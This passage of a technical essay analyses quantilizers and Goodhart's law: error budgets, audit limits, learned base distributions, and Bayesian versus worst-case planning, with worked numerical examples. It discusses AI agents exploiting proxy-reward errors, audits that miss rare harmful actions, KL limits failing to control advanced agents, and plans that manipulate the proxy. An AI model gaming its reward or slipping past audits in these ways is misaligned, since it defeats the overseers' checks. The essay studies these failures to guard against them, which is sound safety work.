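These experiments measured average true reward under real errors, not worst cases. A quantilizer at 10 nats would have a q of about 1 in 22,000, so Taylor's bound would subtract 22,000 times the error budget from its expected proxy score. If true reward is still rising at that point, the reward model's errors must be far less concentrated on the chosen answers than they would be under the adversary in Taylor's bound. There is no reason to expect the 10-nat limit to hold for other models or tasks.

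*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows how bad the errors could be when the bound is on squared error under the base model. One of its proofs constructs a case around a response whose base probability is at least 3/N, so N draws will include it more than 95 per cent of the time. Best-of-N then falls short of the best policy by at least about

0.17 · √N · ε,

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model. With an ε of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.17 for 100 draws and 1.7 for 10,000. An L1 budget would allow still worse. A response with a base probability of 3/N could then be overrated by N/3 times the budget, so the possible loss would grow in proportion to N.

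### The decision to do nothing

None of these experiments tests abstention under an L1 budget. Carey's quantilizers and the policies trained by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues always act, and the language models always answer. Sawarni and colleagues simulate a learner that can abstain, but its uncertainty comes from limited data, not from a bound on a proxy's average error.

The closest evidence is about falling back on a reference policy. An agent that trusted Liu and colleagues' unrestricted worst-case returns would have copied the reference policy in all five environments. It would have done worse each time than with the max-min policies, which had higher true returns. Five environments, with r chosen to suit each one, are too few to tell whether this is typical.

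Carey's version of Video Pinball could be used for a direct test. The hidden penalty is a rate multiplied by the proportion of time the ball spends between the bumpers, so an experimenter could calculate the error budget from the recorded games without converting units. Points in the game can't be negative, so under Taylor's rule the agent would play only if the average human score is higher than the average penalty. The experimenter could raise the rate until the average penalty exceeds the average human score, count a refusal to play as 0, and see whether the agents that still play do better or worse than 0.

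## What the guarantee rests on: the budget, the base distribution and the worst case

In Carey's version of Video Pinball, an experimenter could calculate the error budget exactly because they chose the hidden penalty. Designers of a real system have to estimate the budget, choose a base distribution, and decide whether planning for the worst case makes sense.

### Misjudging the error budget

Suppose the designers of the four-action agent believe that k = 1, but it is really 2. The agent takes C three-quarters of the time and D otherwise, which they think guarantees 4.5. It really guarantees −0.5, while drawing from the top half of the base distribution would have guaranteed 1. If they instead assume that k = 2 when it is really 1, the agent draws from the top half and guarantees 3, when it could have guaranteed 4.5. Each mistake lowers the guarantee by 1.5 compared with the best available,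 but only the first makes it worse than doing nothing.

A quantilizer's guarantee falls by 1/q for each extra unit of the budget k, so a more selective agent, which has a smaller q, can tolerate less error. The guarantee stays above 0 until k reaches 1.9 with q = 0.2, or 2.5 with q = 0.5. Once k exceeds 2.5, no action distribution beats doing nothing.

Designers who are unsure of k can start from the lowest average value they would accept, v, and have the agent draw from every action that scores above v. By the threshold equation, the agent then guarantees at least v for any budget up to E_γ[max(g − v, 0)]. No other distribution can guarantee v for a larger budget, because the adversary could then lower every action below v. The designers only have to judge whether k is within this limit.

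| Lowest acceptable value | Actions the agent keeps | Largest budget at which the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, C, D | 2.5 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 2 |
| 3 | C, D | 1.3 |
| 4.5 | C, D | 1 |
| 10 | D | 0.5 |

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggest instead choosing an acceptable expected overestimate r first, then setting q to k/r. They then ask how to estimate the average error or choose r. Solving Taylor's problem determines r for an agent that cares only about its guarantee. In the example, the best q is 0.2, so the right r is 5. The solution doesn't help with estimating the average error.

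They also worry that adjusting r seems to improve performance, while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the four-action case, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the expected proxy score from 9.5 to 20. If D is truly worth 0, the same change lowers the true value from 4.5 to 0, but someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

### What an audit can show

An audit can estimate k by sampling actions from the base distribution, finding each one's true value, and averaging the errors, but it will miss any errors in actions it doesn't sample.

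Suppose auditors draw n actions and find no errors. If the faulty actions have a total base probability of ε, the audit misses them all with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is about 5 per cent when ε is 3/n. So at 95 per cent confidence, a clean audit rules out only a total fault probability above about 3/n. If the proxy can overrate an action by as much as B, the remaining possible faults could add 3B/n to the average error, or 10 with 3,000 clean draws and a B of 10,000.

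In the four-action example, the agent should do nothing if k is above 2.5. It should therefore still do nothing after a clean audit of 3,000 actions. The auditors would need 12,000 clean draws to bring k down to 2.5, and 30,000 to bring it down to 1.

If losses have no limit, no number of draws is enough to bound the average error. Suppose a proxy is wrong with probability ε and overrates by K/ε when it is wrong. Its average error is K whatever ε is. However long the audit, it will almost certainly find no errors if ε is small enough, so a clean result can't distinguish this proxy from a perfect one. The auditors need a limit on how bad an error can be, and they have to get it from somewhere other than the audit.

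Some published guarantees assume such a limit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which trains a reward model to be cautious, requires every candidate reward to lie between −R and R. That is reasonable for a chatbot's answers if people rate them on a fixed scale, but much less so for a trading system that might crash the market.

Auditors need fewer draws if they sample only from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, where the quantilizer picks its actions. Auditing the whole base distribution limits the average error to 3B/n, which the quantilizer's cap multiplies by 1/q to bound the agent's expected hidden cost. Auditing the top fraction limits that cost to 3B/n directly, so with q = 0.2 it needs only a fifth as many draws for the same guarantee. But these actions also have the most suspicious scores, and the only sure way to find out what one of them does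 may be to carry it out. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a person's judgement can be trusted on proposals that a system has heavily optimised to look good. Auditing the top fraction brings back some of this problem, which auditing ordinary behaviour mostly avoids.

Maximising the proxy can be unsafe even when k is correct and very small. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action can lose by overrating that action and by underrating the best one. Both errors count against the budget, so the agent's regret is at most k divided by the smallest base probability of any action. With k = 0.01, that bound is 0.1 for ten equally common actions and 10,000 for a million. For any fixed, finite set of actions that people sometimes take, a low enough average error makes maximising safe. But for any average error, however low, there is some base distribution under which maximising could go very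 badly.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* finds a similar dependence in language models. If the base model covers good responses well enough everywhere, the regret of best-of-n selection grows only in proportion to the reward model's root-mean-square error, which matches the paper's benchmark for the best achievable rate. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes optimising against a learned reward as effectively a distribution shift, because the designers measured the error on one set of behaviours and the agent then moves to another.

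### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. This works only if someone can vouch for the heap as a whole, and the two ask where such trusted distributions come from.

The usual choice of base distribution is human behaviour, since people tend to avoid even the harms they forget to write down. For example, someone who forgets to tell a robot not to break plates will still break few of them when showing it how to wash up.

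Carey's theorems add a condition on the direction of the errors. They limit the plain average of g − f to k, so underestimates can offset overestimates. If the proxy never underrates an action, the best guarantee comes from quantilizing, as in Taylor's problem. If it can underrate an action by up to c, quantilizing is still best, but the penalty rises from k/q to

[k + (1 − q) · c] / q.

The adversary can now raise the true values of the actions the agent leaves out, and use the allowance this frees to lower the values of the ones it takes. The agent should therefore choose q as if its budget were k + c. For the four actions with k = 1 and c = 1, it should draw from the top half, which guarantees 2. If it kept q = 0.2, it would guarantee only 0.5. Once c reaches 2.5, k + c is 3.5, and the agent can do no better than copy the base distribution, which guarantees 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

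The result changes if the proxy can underrate actions without limit but never overrates one by more than c. The agent should then either always take the top-scoring action or copy people, whichever guarantees more. In the example, always taking D guarantees 10 if c is 10, but copying is better if c is 25.

Quantilizing therefore works better when the proxy leaves out harms than when it leaves out benefits. It also suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough, because the agent then doesn't need a tiny q. The proxy also has to distinguish between fairly common actions, or the agent gains too little from leaving out the ordinary ones.

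#### Ordinary actions may not be harmless

Taylor raised a more basic doubt in 2015. Most ordinary actions may turn out to be very good or very bad because of butterfly effects, with the good and the bad cancelling on average. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm but not the benefit.

Suppose half of all ordinary actions are worth 1,000 more than their proxy scores and half are worth 1,000 less. Copying people would do no harm on average, but a quantilizer whose top fraction contained only actions worth less than their scores would lose 1,000 every time. Under Taylor's absolute-value budget, k would have to be 1,000, and an agent choosing among actions with ordinary scores would never act.

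As long as nobody can foresee these effects, the designers can define the true objective as an average over them, which keeps k small. But Taylor was concerned about a superintelligent system, which could predict which actions would turn out well. If the proxy score depends on those predictions, we no longer have reason to expect the good and bad effects to cancel among the high-scoring actions.

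#### When every high-scoring action is costly

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described several ways in which quantilizers can fail. In the worst, the only way to score highly on the proxy is to take an action that does great hidden harm, so every quantilizer does badly. Armstrong concludes that this mostly means the designers chose a terrible proxy. In the four-action case, making both C and D worthless takes an average error of 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.9. An agent with a correct budget would allow for this error, so the failure comes from underestimating k.

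In his other two cases, q is either too high, so the agent mostly takes mediocre actions, or too low, so only the costly ones are left. He also considered an agent that chooses among all actions scoring within some percentage of the best score, and noted that it was less likely to be mediocre but more likely to keep only costly actions. This agent also has no cap on its probability ratios. In the example, keeping every action that scores at least half the best score leaves only D.

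Armstrong's more promising suggestion was to change the task. The designers could ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave wire-making machinery within the agent's reach. They could then be fairly confident that at least one safe plan, and probably many similar ones, would score well. In Taylor's terms, this helps if it puts more of the base probability on good plans. Suppose people took C half the time and A only 15 per cent of the time. With k = 1, the best quantilizer would draw from C and D with q = 0.55 and guarantee about 5.45. If k were 2, the same quantilizer would still guarantee about 3.64, compared with −0.5 in the original example.

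#### When the agent only has a model of what people do

An agent usually has to learn its base distribution, and a learned model gives some probability to actions that people never take. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 per cent to action E, which has a proxy score of 30. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 will take E 5 per cent of the time, and will calculate that its largest ratio of action probability to base probability is 5. If people actually take E once in a million times, the true ratio is 50,000, and if they never take it, the agent has no guarantee.

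In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a related result, that limiting the KL divergence from a base policy does not reliably control an advanced agent when that policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Their proof uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, though they thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure exactly.

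A quantilizer's cap is stricter than a KL limit, so the theorem about KL limits doesn't apply to it directly. But the cap is only as reliable as the base probabilities it uses, and the guarantee depends most on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate from a sample.

### The case for expecting the worst

Even if k and γ are right and there is no adversary, the usual reason to plan for one is that choosing by the proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* gives a simple model in which the proxy is the true value plus normally distributed noise. An action with a very high score probably has a high true value, but probably also a large error in its favour. The average error over ordinary actions therefore understates the error on the chosen one.

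This is a good reason to discount high scores but, by itself, a poor reason to assume the worst. Suppose true values and errors are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average absolute error is then about 0.80. An agent that draws from the top 1 per cent has an average proxy score of about 3.77 and an average true value of about 1.88. Its scores are too high by about 1.88 on average, while Taylor's bound allows for an average error of 80. An agent that knew only the scores and that k = 0.80 would do nothing, because its positive scores average only 0.56 under the base distribution. It would miss an average gain of 1.88, even though these errors can't cause the disaster it was trying to avoid.

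Errors in learned proxies are often less evenly spread. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) studies models trained on people's choices between pairs of options, and points out that estimates for options that rarely appear in the data are prone to large statistical errors. A poor option that appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck can look excellent. The paper proves that some common training methods can favor such an option even when rewards are bounded, and that staying close to the initial model isn't enough to prevent this. We should therefore expect a learned proxy to be least accurate on the rare actions that Taylor's adversary would target.

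Demski and Garrabrant also argue that a large enough space of plans is bound to contain some that behave like adversaries, for example by setting up another system that manipulates the proxy.

### The Bayesian objection

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that maximising expected value can be right even when the proxy is probably flawed. In the paper's example, a robot stands between two squares and can move one square per turn. It earns 1 for each turn it spends on one of the squares, but it has no way to find out which. It thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that the left square is the rewarded one, so its best policy is to go left and stay there.

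Armstrong points out that even someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have approved of the policy before knowing which square would be favoured, although it looks like a typical case of a machine sticking to one guess. That person would have expected an average of about 0.5 per turn, whereas a robot that walked back and forth would spend half its time in the middle and reach the right-hand square only one turn in four.

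According to Armstrong, we fear this kind of behaviour because we know things about our values that the robot example leaves out. He lists four conditions under which a Bayesian agent shouldn't give us much cause for concern:

- It averages over the possible objectives and doesn't just pick the likeliest one.
- The true objective is among the possibilities, and the agent doesn't mark it down for being complicated.
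- The objectives are on comparable scales, so that one which is easy to satisfy doesn't take over.
- If more of a good thing becomes less valuable as it accumulates, the agent knows this.

The fourth condition can change behaviour a great deal. If rewards shrink even slightly with each visit to a square, and the robot discounts the future, its best policy is to return to both squares for ever. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to meet.

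The same reasoning applies to the four actions. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the proxy is exactly right and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that D is worth 0. Always taking D then has an expected value of 18, and the best quantilizer for k = 1 has an expected value of 9. The agent should prefer C to D only if it thinks the chance that D is worthless is above 70 per cent. If the agent's beliefs are sound, using the quantilizer gives up half the available value.

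In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that anyone who plans for the worst case should have a reason to think this works better than averaging. That reason is information, so the agent can add it to its beliefs and weigh the danger against other gains. An agent that looks only at the minimum can't do this, and may give up an unlimited amount of one good thing for a tiny chance of improving whichever thing is currently worst.

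### What the Bayesian agent has to know

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies that an average of flawed proxies is itself a flawed proxy. The average may withstand more optimisation than any single proxy in it, but we have no general reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimisation.

Even an agent that gives the true objective a decent probability may choose a plan that does nothing for it. Suppose the agent gives the true objective a probability of 40 per cent and divides the rest among objectives that all favour a different plan. If each plan is worth 1 under the objectives that favour it and 0 under the others, the agent expects 0.6 from the wrong plan and 0.4 from the right one, so it chooses the wrong one. The essay concludes that, without further assumptions, only a probability above a half guarantees the true objective any consideration, though it adds that plausible objectives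 probably overlap a good deal.

The true objective may also be missing from the agent's hypotheses. Bayesian guarantees usually assume *realizability*, meaning that one of those hypotheses is true, but an agent that is a small part of a complicated world can't list every possibility. In a reply below the essay, someone who is very probably Armstrong accepts that realizability is necessary and describes an attempt to secure it by defining the true objective as the result of a fixed procedure. Experience can correct an agent that keeps overestimating ordinary actions, but it does little to correct extreme scores that the agent has hardly ever seen.

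Knowing something about Goodhart's law itself might help the agent. *All I know is Goodhart* starts with an agent that considers every pattern of errors exactly as likely as its mirror image. Its expected errors cancel, so it maximises the proxy. If it also knows that the proxy-maximising policy is worse than some default on the true objective, the errors no longer cancel and it should choose differently. A commenter objects that this may help very little, because the agent can pick another high-scoring policy that the information doesn't cover. For example, if an action has a hundred slightly different versions and the agent learns that the top-scoring one is bad, it may choose the second-highest.

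### Do the errors respond to the agent?

A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives a case in which averaging isn't enough. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has laid landmines. If the driver can predict where the mines are likely to be, they can use ordinary probability to find the safest route. If the driver knows only that the opponent wants to hit the vehicle, they should use game theory and choose a route at random. Suppose there are five routes and one mine, and the opponent knows the driver's habits. A driver who always takes the same route will hit the mine every time, but one who picks among the five with equal probability will hit it only a fifth of the time.

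Armstrong is right that a Bayesian agent can match the value that max-min guarantees. In the four-action game, an agent that believed the adversary had made its best choice would expect 4.5. But that belief gives it no reason to randomise, and it would get 0 if it always took D and the errors depended on its habits.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how the errors arise. If they are oversights that predate the agent's plans, and the agent has sound beliefs about where they are, it should maximise expected value. If someone can exploit the agent's habits, it should randomise. The choice is harder when the errors are probably oversights but the agent has no sound beliefs about where they are. It can use max-min without such beliefs, but it then needs a correct k, accurate probabilities for rare actions and the right value for doing nothing.

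An agent that knows something about where the errors are can take an intermediate position. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* proposes planning for the worst case only among reward functions in a chosen class. Its guarantee requires that the true reward be in that class (realizability) and that the data cover some high-quality policy well.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes the scores of responses that seem unfamiliar before picking the best of N. It measures unfamiliarity by how badly a trained network matches a fixed one. In the paper's simplified model, the proxy weights the relevant features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. With enough training data and a penalty of about the right size, the response chosen with the penalty has a higher true reward than the one chosen without it, and the gap grows at least in proportion to √log N. The right penalty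 depends on how much weight the proxy gives to the irrelevant features, so designers would have to estimate that weight too.

Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's robot, pointed out that the example assumes the agent can't learn more about the true objective. If it can, optimising its current best guess is almost always worse. Taylor's problem makes the same assumption. In the four-action example, information that reduced k from 2 to 1 would raise the best guarantee from 1 to 4.5, so the agent should be willing to give up to 3.5 to get it.
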